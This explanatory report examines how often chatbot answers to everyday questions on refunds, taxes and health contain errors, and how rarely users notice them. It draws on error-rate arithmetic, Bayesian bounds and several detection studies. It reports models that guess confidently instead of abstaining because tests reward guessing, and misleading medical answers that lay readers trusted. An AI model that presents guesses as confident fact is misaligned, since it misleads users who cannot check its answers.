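# How reliable are a chatbot's everyday answers when the user cannot easily spot the errors?

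## What counts as an error in an everyday answer, and which errors can a user see?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. People ask them when a tax return is due, whether two medicines can be taken together, how long to roast a chicken or how to get a refund from a shop. Mostly they ask because they do not know the answer, so they usually lack the knowledge needed to spot a mistake.

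### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next, given the question and the answer so far, and adding one word or fragment of a word. Developers give it this ability in pretraining, by training it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text isn't labelled true or false. Spelling and brackets follow regular patterns, so models that are large enough rarely get them wrong. Arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts, such as a pet's birthday (OpenAI's example), follow no pattern. A refund deadline is more like the birthday than the spelling. "You have 30 days" and "you have 60 days" are equally good English, and a model can produce either one in the same confident tone.

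A model could avoid some of these mistakes by abstaining, or saying something like "I don't know." OpenAI argues that the usual tests discourage this because they count only right answers, so a model can score higher by guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, two of OpenAI's small models from 2025 had similar accuracy, with o4-mini getting 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong.

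With web search switched on, the program first fetches pages that seem relevant and adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes its answer in the same way as before, but with better material. This helps a good deal with recent or obscure facts if the search finds the right page. If it finds an old page, or one about another country, the answer can be wrong and still read just as smoothly. The model can also garble a correct page.

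### What people ask

"Everyday tasks" means questions whose answers people use to run their own lives: how-to advice, look-ups, recipes, purchases, health, money and official paperwork. The term excludes essays, fiction, pictures and programming. The largest count of what people ask is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages from individual ChatGPT accounts up to September 2026 and excludes company accounts. A language model sorts a million messages a month by topic. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, analysed the files and found that practical guidance was the most common use, at 28.1% of September's messages, with writing at 21.4%. Seeking information, which includes facts, products for sale and cooking, made up 20.2%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*. Guidance and information together make up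 48.3%, which somewhat overstates the everyday share because guidance includes tutoring and brainstorming.

The decimals suggest more precision than the method has. For June 2025, Signals puts information-seeking at 18.3% of messages, while a paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers put it at 24% by the middle of that year, using the same classifier instructions. Search Engine Journal found no explanation for the gap in OpenAI's release. The broad ranking looks more reliable. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that practical guidance and information-seeking dominated there too by 2025.

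Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults chose to share between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, the main topic of 10.2% of conversations. Politics, government and law made up 7.8%, and over half of those conversations concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Participants opted in, so they may not represent the population, but surveys also show heavy use for health. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults, 25% said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms and 20% to understand lab results. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* reports OpenAI's figure of 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including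 bills and claims.

Many such questions ask for more than a fact. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), a study of real conversations on legal matters, found that 62.5% included a request for advice on rights and options, meaning what the person can or should do in a particular situation. A test meant to include each kind of question about as often as it appears in real use has to take its proportions from figures like these.

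### One answer, eight claims

Take an invented case. A washing machine stops draining twelve days after delivery, and the buyer asks a chatbot how to get the money back from the online shop. The reply makes eight claims, a claim being one statement that somebody can check and find true or false:

1. The shop, and not the manufacturer, is responsible for the fault.
2. A fault that appears in the first six months counts as present on delivery unless the shop proves otherwise.
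3. The buyer can reject the machine for a full refund within 60 days of delivery.
4. The refund includes the original delivery charge.
5. The shop pays for collecting the machine.
6. The order confirmation is enough as proof of purchase.
7. The shop has 14 days to pay once it accepts the return.
8. After the refund period the buyer can still ask for a repair or a replacement.

Suppose that in the buyer's country, which is also invented, the refund deadline is 30 days and the other seven claims are true. Suppose too that a rejection counts only if the buyer sends it in writing, and that the reply omits this.

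The 60-day deadline is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a chatbot presents as fact. The missing rule about writing is an omission, a gap that makes an answer misleading or unsafe even if every claim in it is true. Even if the deadline had been right, a buyer who phoned the shop on day 20 instead of writing would not have got a refund.

Researchers disagree on whether both faults are hallucinations. OpenAI's definition, "plausible but false statements", covers only the deadline. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) describes two published schemes, each with six types of error. The first includes outdatedness and incompleteness, which roughly matches omission. The second has neither and sorts false statements into types such as wrong names and outright inventions. A grader, the person or model that decides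 whether a claim or answer is correct, would probably find two faults in the washing-machine answer under the first scheme and one under the second. When graders are unsure or disagree, a study needs adjudication, a second review that settles whether a suspected error is real.

A chatbot can give a wrong deadline for several reasons. If it says 60 days but the user's country shortened the period to 30 last year, the answer is outdated. If 60 days is the rule in a neighboring country, the answer is for the wrong country. An answer can also be for the wrong version of a product, as when a buyer asks how to clear the drain filter and gets instructions for the previous model, whose filter is behind a different panel. Each of these answers was once correct or is correct for another country or model, so a user who looks for confirmation may well find a genuine page that supports it. For the same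 reason, nobody can grade such an answer without first specifying the date, place and product.

Errors also differ in severity. A major error could harm the finances, health, safety or legal rights of a person who acts on it. A minor error is false but would change little or nothing that the person does. The 60-day deadline is a major error. If the shop really had 10 days to pay instead of 14, that error would be minor for most buyers. The line between major and minor is a matter of judgement and studies draw it in different places, so an error rate means little unless the study states which errors it counts.

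### From claim errors to answer errors

The claim error rate is the share of checked claims that are false. The washing-machine answer has one false claim out of eight, so its claim error rate is 12.5%. The answer error rate is the share of whole answers that contain at least one error of a stated severity, and by that measure this answer counts as faulty. A chatbot can therefore have a low claim error rate and a much higher answer error rate.

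The arithmetic is short. Let *q* be the claim error rate and *k* the number of claims in an answer. Each claim is true with probability 1 − *q*. If errors strike independently, all *k* claims are true with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

At a 2% claim error rate and eight claims this is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%. Roughly one answer in seven contains an error although 98 claims in 100 are true. Longer answers fare worse:

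| Claim error rate | 4 claims | 8 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 33% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 64% |

For 95% of its eight-claim answers to contain no errors, a chatbot can get only about 0.6% of its claims wrong.

Real errors are not independent, though. If a model uses the neighbouring country's law, it may get the refund deadline, the collection costs and the payment period all wrong, while the next user's answer has no errors. Clustering lowers the answer error rate for a given claim error rate, because the same number of false claims falls in fewer answers. With 2% of claims false and eight claims in every answer, the answer error rate can range from 2%, if every claim in each faulty answer is false, to 16%, if no answer has more than one false claim. The formula's 15% is close to the maximum, so it is better read as a near-worst case than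 as a forecast.

A chart in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how far off an estimate of the share of answers with errors can be when it is calculated from the share of incorrect claims. On real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing, OpenAI found that 4.5% of claims were incorrect for gpt-5-thinking, its new reasoning model at the time, with an average of 7.2 correct claims per answer. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one, but OpenAI reported 4.8%. For the older model o3, with 12.7% of claims incorrect, the same formula gives about 70%, against a reported 22.0%. Part of the gap is surely because the answer figures count only answers with a major error, while the claim figures count every incorrect claim. Errors clustering in the same answers probably accounts for some of the rest, but the two effects can't be separated using the chart. Converting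 one published rate into the other is therefore unreliable without knowing both definitions.

### How errors come to light

None of these rates depends on whether anybody notices the errors. For that, timing matters most.

Some errors are obviously absurd, and most cooks would notice a cake recipe that calls for 40 teaspoons of salt. Such errors may be rarer in chatbot answers than in human writing. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted 234 corrections from a Japanese newspaper and found 15 in which a number had the wrong order of magnitude (two tons for 20,000 tons) and 11 with the wrong unit or period. Among 620 wrong answers from two collections of language-model hallucinations, they found only one that contained either kind of error or a third kind, a spelling slip peculiar to Japanese. Most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones, and many wrong names were of the right type,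 such as one former prime minister in place of another. An answer that gives 60 days instead of 30 fits this pattern and doesn't look odd. The evidence is limited, because the wrong numbers came from a collection whose creators had induced its errors on purpose.

Users discover other errors when they try to follow the answer. A menu may be missing from the phone's settings, or a drain filter may not be behind the panel described in the answer. These mistakes waste a few minutes, sometimes more, but the user notices them immediately and has little doubt that the answer was wrong.

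Errors about deadlines, taxes and entitlements take longer to show up. A taxpayer might claim a deduction on a chatbot's advice and learn months later that it does not apply. By then the taxpayer barely remembers the conversation, and several other things could explain the problem.

Some errors never surface. For example, a chatbot may wrongly tell a tenant that she earns too much for a rent rebate. If she then does not apply, no office will correct her. False answers such as "you can't" or "it's too late" are especially likely to go undiscovered, because users who believe them do not take the step that would expose the error. Omissions are also hard to spot, because there is no sentence for the reader to doubt.

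These differences distort any record of errors that relies on users. A user-flagged set is a collection of conversations that users reported as containing a factual error. It will tend to include many missing menus but few unclaimed rebates. It can also include true claims that users wrongly doubted, as when a buyer refuses to believe that the shop pays for collection. The false alarm rate is how often readers or graders report an error in an answer that has none. The detection rate is the probability that a given reader notices an error when the answer contains one. An undetected error is one that the person relying on the answer does not notice.

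How a user discovers an error depends on what they do next as well as on the error. Three buyers of the washing machine would all see no errors in the answer when they first read it. One rejects the machine by email on day 14, gets the refund and never learns that the deadline was wrong. Another sees no hurry, goes on holiday and emails on day 45, and the shop refuses. The third telephones on day 20, learns in week six that a phone call does not count, and may well blame the shop.

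## What does it prove if a user noticed no errors?

How far we can trust the washing-machine buyers' first impression depends on how often they would see nothing wrong in a bad answer. The same arithmetic applies when doctors interpret a negative blood test.

### One answer

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a chatbot's answers contain an error, and that the user notices something wrong in 20% of those and wrongly suspects 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 contain an error, and the user notices 40 of these and misses 160. Of the 800 answers without an error, the user wrongly suspects 16 and accepts 784. So 944 answers look fine to the user, and 160 of those, or about 17%, contain an error. Noticing no errors has therefore lowered the chance that an answer contains one only from 20% to about 17%.

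In general, a share *p*(1 − *d*) of all answers contain an error that the reader misses, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) contain no error and raise no alarm. Dividing the missed errors by everything that looked fine gives

P(error | none noticed) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. With a 2% false alarm rate it gives these chances that an answer contains an error after the reader has noticed none:

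| Chance of an error before reading | *d* = 20% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 6.4% |

Readers learn a lot from finding no errors if they catch nine in ten, but nothing if they are as likely to suspect a good answer as a bad one (*d* = *f*).

Veterinary scientists have worked on a version of this problem for four decades, because countries that trade cattle have to show that an infection nobody has found in their herds is really absent. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". They use measures such as the negative predictive value, the probability that the infection is absent when the tests have found nothing.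 For the user above, the equivalent figure is 83%, so trusting only the answers that look fine is slightly more reliable than trusting every answer unread, which would be right 80% of the time.

Suspecting an error is much stronger evidence than not noticing one. Of the 56 answers the user suspected, 40 were wrong, so a suspicion raises the chance of an error from 20% to 71%.

### Many answers

People who vouch for a chatbot have usually asked it dozens of questions and never noticed an error.

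Start with an ideal user who checks every claim and misses nothing. If a share *p* of answers contain an error and errors strike independently, the chance of finding none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that still fits reasonably well with such a record is, by convention, the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. If 30 operations have no complications, the true complication rate could still be as high as about 10%. The same upper bound applies to a chatbot's error rate if 30 fully checked answers contain no errors. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated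 Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* reports nearly the same calculation for African swine fever on the island of Atauro in Timor-Leste. Using a test with an estimated detection rate of 98%, investigators would need 29 random samples without a positive to rule out infection in 10% of a population of 5,000, at the usual 5% risk of being wrong.

Ordinary readers do not come close to 98%. If the user notices only a share *d* of errors and raises no false alarms, the chance of noticing an error in any one answer is *pd*, and the chance of noticing none in *n* answers is (1 − *pd*)^*n*. The same steps as before then give *p* ≈ 3/(*nd*). In other words, take the rule of three and divide by the detection rate. Meletis and colleagues give the matching formula for cattle, in which the chance of finding at least one infected animal is 1 − (1 − *p* × sensitivity)^*n* and sensitivity is the veterinary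 word for *d*. The exact 95% upper bounds on the answer error rate, when the user has noticed nothing, are:

| Answers read | *d* = 100% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 19% | 48% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

A user who catches one error in five and has seen nothing wrong in thirty answers can't rule out that almost half of those answers contained an error.

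Setting *f* to zero is fairly reasonable if the user looks up each suspicious claim. Veterinary programmes do it because they follow up every positive test until they have confirmed or dismissed it. For surveys without such follow-up, *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives a formula that includes false alarms. With *f* at 2%, the 48% becomes 42%, because false alarms make a clean record rarer at every error rate.

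The user cannot separate the chatbot's error rate, *p*, from their own chance of noticing an error, *d*. A chatbot with a 5% answer error rate, read by someone who notices one error in five, produces an average of one noticed error per hundred answers, the same as a chatbot with a 1% rate read by someone who notices every error. In both cases, the user has a 74% chance of noticing no errors in thirty answers. Reading more answers only gives a more precise estimate of the product *pd*. To learn *p*, the user needs a separate estimate of *d*, which requires finding out about errors they missed.

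The 48% is an upper bound, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, an article about estimating the probability of events that have not happened yet, warns that such bounds can backfire when used in later decisions, and recommends starting from what one already knows. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot's error rate is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. After thirty answers with no errors noticed and *d* at 20%, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to about 72%, so the user has learned something. If the user were certain to catch every error, the same result would raise that probability to over 99%.

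### Why the detection rate does not stay put

So far *d* has been fixed. In practice it varies with the question, the person and probably how long they have used the chatbot. This variation mostly makes a clean record look better than it is.

Because people mostly ask about what they don't know, detection is likely to be worst on the questions that they actually put.

Users also don't reliably sense when to look something up. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with the help of a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. They could consult any other source, earned a small bonus per question, and had a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened. Of the 199, 82 consulted sources other than AI on all six questions and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether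 they looked elsewhere. Their decision depended on how much they trusted chatbots in general and, to a lesser degree, on how hard they thought the question was for a chatbot. The questions were deliberately tricky, so people might do better with plainer errors. Still, two users who have noticed no errors may differ greatly in how many they would catch, depending on how often they check other sources.

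Whether users check an answer probably also depends on the subject. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health, but only 59% said so for everyday information. The survey measured concern rather than checking, but people probably check more when they are more concerned. Even when the stakes are high, they don't always check. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied Reddit users who had acted on legal advice from AI and found that most reported no verification of any kind, though some may have checked without mentioning it.

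A good outcome is weak evidence that a chatbot's advice was right if wrong advice would usually have led to the same outcome. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to preserve green beans by boiling the sealed jars in an ordinary pot. Boiling water doesn't reliably kill the spores that cause botulism, but most jars contain no dangerous growth anyway, so the person may eat the beans for years and count every jar as a success. Similarly, a taxpayer who claims a deduction that doesn't apply may get the refund because nobody at the tax office checked the claim.

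Each apparently good answer may also make the user trust the chatbot more and check the next answer a little less, so that *d* falls while the clean record grows. Several findings fit this. The 115 university students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) trusted it more if they used it often. Participants in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave survey, rated AI as more reliable over time. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people with higher trust opened fewer outside sources and were less likely to get the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

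Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no such link. Among 153 frequent chatbot users, the correlation between trust and double-checking was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17, and 67% said they double-check information before acting on it. This rules out a strong relationship in that group but not a weak one. The participants were mostly young, and three quarters came from computing or engineering. More importantly, they described their own habits in a single survey item each, while Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did. The two studies may both be right about what they measured, since people can sincerely report a habit they follow only sometimes. The recorded behaviour seems the better guide to *d*. But Yazan and colleagues compared different people and measured trust after the task, so it is plausible but not yet shown that a person checks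 less as their own trust grows.

This can happen even to a careful user. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a perfectly rational person who receives AI advice and then decides whether further information is worth the effort of getting it. The advice can shift her beliefs enough that checking no longer seems worthwhile, even though the advice is not yet accurate enough to replace the check. She then saves effort but makes worse final decisions.

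Users may notice a smaller share of a chatbot's errors because the chatbot gets better. When people look for something rare, they tend to conclude more often that it is absent, and they miss more of the cases that do occur. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studies this prevalence effect with images of white blood cells. It is a guess whether the effect carries over to reading chatbot answers. If it does, the chatbot's improvement will look larger than it is. Suppose the share of answers with errors halves from 10% to 5%, and *d*, the share of those errors the user notices, drops from 40% to 20%. Noticed errors then fall from four per hundred answers to one, so a twofold improvement looks fourfold to the user.

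Finally, an average detection rate can hide kinds of error that users never detect, like the one that cost the tenant her rent rebate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this problem in formal testing, where an imperfect checker labels outputs as failures or successes. Its guarantee requires every kind of failure to have some chance of a true audit, because testers might otherwise never detect it. Everyday users have no such audit, so for errors they could never notice, the upper bound stays at 100% no matter how many answers they read.

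### One person's questions are a narrow sample

The rule of three also assumes that the answers are independent and come from the whole range of questions that the conclusion covers. One person's questions rarely span that range, because they concern one country's laws, one make of phone, one family's health and a few hobbies. People also tend to stop asking about subjects on which a chatbot has given them poor answers, so the later record contains fewer errors than it otherwise would.

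Similar questions carry less information than varied ones. Statisticians express this with the design effect, which *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives as

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*,

where *b* is the number of observations from one group, such as cows in a herd, and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of observations by *D* gives the number of independent ones that they are worth. If someone asks thirty questions about the same phone and *ρ* is 0.2, then *D* is 6.8 and the thirty answers count as about four. Four clean answers can't exclude an error rate of 50%, even if the user misses nothing. The 0.2 is an assumption, and at 0.05 the thirty answers would count as about twelve.

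Engineers who certify safety-critical software worry that a long run without failures may not mean the software is reliable. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several other explanations: the inputs may all have been easy, the procedure for generating test cases may systematically avoid the software's weak spots, or the checker may fail to recognise failures. Similar explanations can apply when a chatbot user notices no errors.

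They also show that a small doubt about independence can greatly weaken the conclusion. In one of their examples, software completes 100,000 runs without a failure. An assessor who assumes that the runs are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below about 0.005%. If the assessor instead gives a 0.35% prior probability to the runs being positively correlated, so that successes tend to follow successes, the bound rises to 10% under the most pessimistic beliefs compatible with the evidence. This is a worst case by design, and a person choosing a recipe doesn't need the standards of a nuclear plant. But in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the same researchers conclude that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic", and chatbot users make that assumption without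 noticing.

Seeing a few failures can justify more confidence than seeing none. In Salako and Zhao's model, an isolated failure among many successes shows that the runs don't all have to turn out the same way. A chatbot user who occasionally catches an error also knows that their questions sometimes reach the chatbot's weak spots and that they can detect some of its errors.

### When the impression is good evidence

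None of this makes personal experience worthless. An impression is informative when *d* is high, and a user can often tell whether it is.

Noticing no errors is stronger evidence when the reader already knows the answer. A pharmacist who reads what a chatbot writes about two medicines she dispenses every day might well notice nine errors in ten. Finding none would then lower the chance of an error from 20% to 2.5%. General expertise is less dependable. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors, including 55% of the largest ones, and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, finding nothing wrong lowers a 20% chance of an error only to 13%. Ratings are partly matters of judgement, so experts may do better on plain facts. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues,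 people who felt more familiar with a topic were *less* likely to get the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

An immediate test can serve the same purpose for someone with no expertise. If a chatbot explains where to find a phone setting, the user can open the menu and see whether it's there. They can check a spreadsheet formula on figures they have already added up. Passing a test is good evidence only if a wrong answer would probably fail it, which is true of the phone menu but not of the jar of beans. The test also covers only the part of the answer that the user tried. For example, finding the setting doesn't confirm the chatbot's claim that changing it won't void the guarantee.

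A larger and more varied set of answers also helps, provided that the user catches a decent share of errors. If *d* is 90% and the user notices no errors in a hundred varied answers, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. If *d* is 20%, it takes around 450 answers to reach the same bound.

How varied the tasks need to be depends on what the user wants to conclude. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) surveyed technical users about "vibe-testing", or informally trying out models on tasks from their own work. Of those surveyed, 86% had noticed a gap between their own experience and models' rankings on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. A narrow sample of tasks from a user's own work is the right one for finding out whether a chatbot suits that work. An accountant who tests every spreadsheet formula before using it may have excellent grounds for relying on a chatbot for formulas.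 Those grounds don't extend to her questions about medicines, where she knows less and has no quick test.

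## How often do people notice a chatbot's errors?

Measuring how often readers notice errors requires researchers who know where the errors are and readers who don't. Few experiments are set up this way. Many instead measure something related, such as how confident readers are in an answer or whether they adopt it, and their questions come mostly from medicine, exams and quizzes rather than everyday matters such as refunds or tax. In a medical study that provides one of the most direct measurements, readers whose task was to find errors missed about four in five.

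### Readers whose job was to find errors

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, examined 541 chatbot responses to questions that a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis or children's infections. The questions covered symptoms, treatment, the cost of care, and where to find a doctor. The responses came from two fairly small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

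The search for errors had three stages. In the first, called first-pass annotation, 20 people read the responses: eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. Each reader rated a response as a whole, then marked any section (roughly a paragraph or list item) that contained an error. Most responses had at least two readers. In the second stage, OpenAI's GPT-5 classified each section separately as containing a factual problem or not.

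In the third stage, adjudication, at least one medical expert and at least one fact-checker reviewed any section on which the first readers disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. The expert judged the section from memory, then read the comments from the first readers and GPT-5 and could change the verdict. The fact-checker had to look for published evidence.

This produced 834 adjudicated sections. Cecil and Freedman paired each first reader's judgement of a section with each expert's, giving every section equal weight. In 70.3% of the pairs, the first reader passed a section that the expert called an error. In only 2.6%, the first reader marked an error that the expert rejected. When fact-checkers took the place of experts, the share of pairs with a missed error was 63.6%.

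The 70% does not measure the share of errors that people miss, because nearly all of these sections went to adjudication after a person or GPT-5 had flagged a possible error. In 389 of them, only GPT-5 had flagged a problem, so the first readers had missed any errors the experts confirmed. In another 402, the first readers had disagreed, so at least one of them had passed the section. The many sections that nobody suspected are not included.

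A better estimate uses a larger set of 1,730 sections, which includes the undisputed ones and assumes the first readers' unanimous verdicts on those were correct. A single first reader caught 21% of the faulty sections (95% confidence interval 18% to 23%), or 20% using the fact-checkers' verdicts. When first readers did mark an error, they were usually right. The experts agreed with them 87% of the time and the fact-checkers 75%.

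The true detection rate could be lower than 21%, because errors that neither the readers nor GPT-5 suspected count as correct text. It could also be higher, because the experts counted some faults that the first readers' instructions had left out, such as wrong citations and omissions, and persuasive comments could have led experts to see errors that weren't there. About 20% of the expert judgements changed to "error" only after the expert had read the comments. But even if a third of the confirmed errors were spurious and the first readers had marked none of those, the detection rate would rise only to about 31%.

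Some of the disputed errors were serious. In 35% of the judgements they made before reading any comments, the experts said the section contained a major error, meaning one that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. In 30%, they said it contained a minor error.

These rates are for individual sections, and the rate for whole answers can be well above them. If a reader has a 21% chance of catching each faulty section, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one error in an answer with three faulty sections is 51%. The detection rate is lowest for an answer that is right except in one place, like the washing-machine reply with its wrong deadline.

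Cecil and Freedman also planted errors by instructing GPT-4.1 to insert a false statement in 140 of the responses. In 35 sections where the instruction should have produced an error, neither the first readers nor GPT-5 found one. These can't all be counted as misses, because a model doesn't always insert an error when told to. *EduPanel* gives a firmer figure for planted errors. Its experts caught 44%, about twice the rate of the medical readers, though the experts were checking ratings instead of long prose.

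The low rate does not seem limited to these 20 readers. MedExpert is an older collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, in which experts had already marked the errors. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 on it and sent new medical experts a sample of the sections where GPT-5 and the original experts disagreed. The new experts found errors in 51 of the 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original experts had passed. Some errors were trivial or outside what the collection was meant to record, such as a claim about stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that samples the fluid around a fetus. But a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the same test could have caused harm.

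### Good impressions of faulty answers

Most users read an answer once and form a general impression. The overall ratings in the same study are closer to this than the section-by-section search, because readers gave the ratings first. They rated each response on a three-point scale. The top score meant that the medically relevant claims were accurate, and the middle score meant that the response was mostly accurate but had some errors.

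The correlation between a response's average rating and its share of faulty sections was −0.39, where −1 would mean the ratings tracked the errors perfectly and 0 would mean the two were unrelated. Among responses with three or more sections, most of those with the highest possible average rating contained at least one faulty section, and in several more than half the sections were faulty. Even when every section of a one- or two-section response contained an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate". Some of these errors were minor, and a reader might sensibly overlook a wrong journal reference, though the scale had a middle score for minor errors.

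The medical readers at least knew they were looking for errors. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested 300 members of the public in three experiments. They took 150 questions patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". By the study's scoring, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% low. Participants then saw a mixture of doctors' replies and AI answers of high and low accuracy.

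When participants didn't know who had written each answer, they rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies. They also reported a strong tendency to follow potentially harmful advice in those AI answers and to seek unnecessary medical attention.

One of the sample questions shows how such an answer can go unnoticed. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. The model's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Someone who has never heard of the condition would see nothing wrong with that answer, and its caution makes it sound more careful than the doctor's no.

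The experiment shows that a layperson's good opinion of a medical answer is a poor guide to whether physicians would endorse it. It doesn't give a detection rate, because participants rated answers rather than looking for errors. "Low accuracy" also includes answers that most of the physicians marked only "maybe". Matching the doctors was not a demanding standard, since they had typed their replies for a website, some with spelling mistakes and broken sentences.

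### Confidence in right and wrong answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a chatbot's answer was correct. The participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer. The explanations came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for exam-style multiple-choice questions, and from a small version of GPT-4o for trivia questions. All three models are old now, but the experiment was mainly about how people judge the answers.

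A language model's confidence in an answer can also be measured, though users normally never see it. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability the model assigns to the option it picked, compared with the other options. For the trivia questions, the researchers gave the model its own answer back, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". They could then compare the model's probability with the reader's estimate for the same answer.

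Readers overestimated how often the models were right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities, which readers did not see. This difference is called the discrimination gap. It means the models often had some information about which answers were doubtful that did not reach the readers.

The overestimate comes partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have guessed too high even with a fair opinion of chatbots. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap as easily, because a reader who expects too much of every answer can still rate wrong answers lower than right ones.

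In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot was wrong on three of six tricky questions. This helps to show whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones or merely trust the chatbot more or less overall. The wrong answers were always plausible. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot would name the malaria mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress of Nepal and northern India.

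When the chatbot was wrong, a participant's odds of choosing the right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 31% lower for each standard deviation of extra trust in chatbots. When the chatbot was right, they were about 70% higher. Belief that a question was hard for a chatbot had the opposite effect, making the odds about two and a half times as high when the chatbot was wrong and cutting them by nearly 80% when it was right. So trust and suspicion mostly changed how readily people agreed with the chatbot, whether or not its answer was right.

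Chatbot literacy looks more useful. The researchers measured it by asking people how well they knew seven terms, including "hallucination" and "large language model". People who scored one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and they did not do detectably worse when it was right. They did not look things up more often. They may have been better at judging what they found, but the study can't show this, because people who know such terms probably have other skills too.

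### Why readers miss errors

A long answer, a confident tone and an unfamiliar subject often occur together, so an observer can't tell which of them misled the reader. Telling them apart requires experiments that change one feature at a time, which researchers have run for only some of the suspected causes.

The evidence is best for length and tone. In a second round of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models rewrite their explanations at three lengths and with three degrees of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When explanations opened with doubtful language for the model's low-confidence answers and firm language for its high-confidence ones, readers estimated the answers' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

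However, people can also misplace their trust in short answers. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, the low-accuracy answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' replies 47, and the two did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score.

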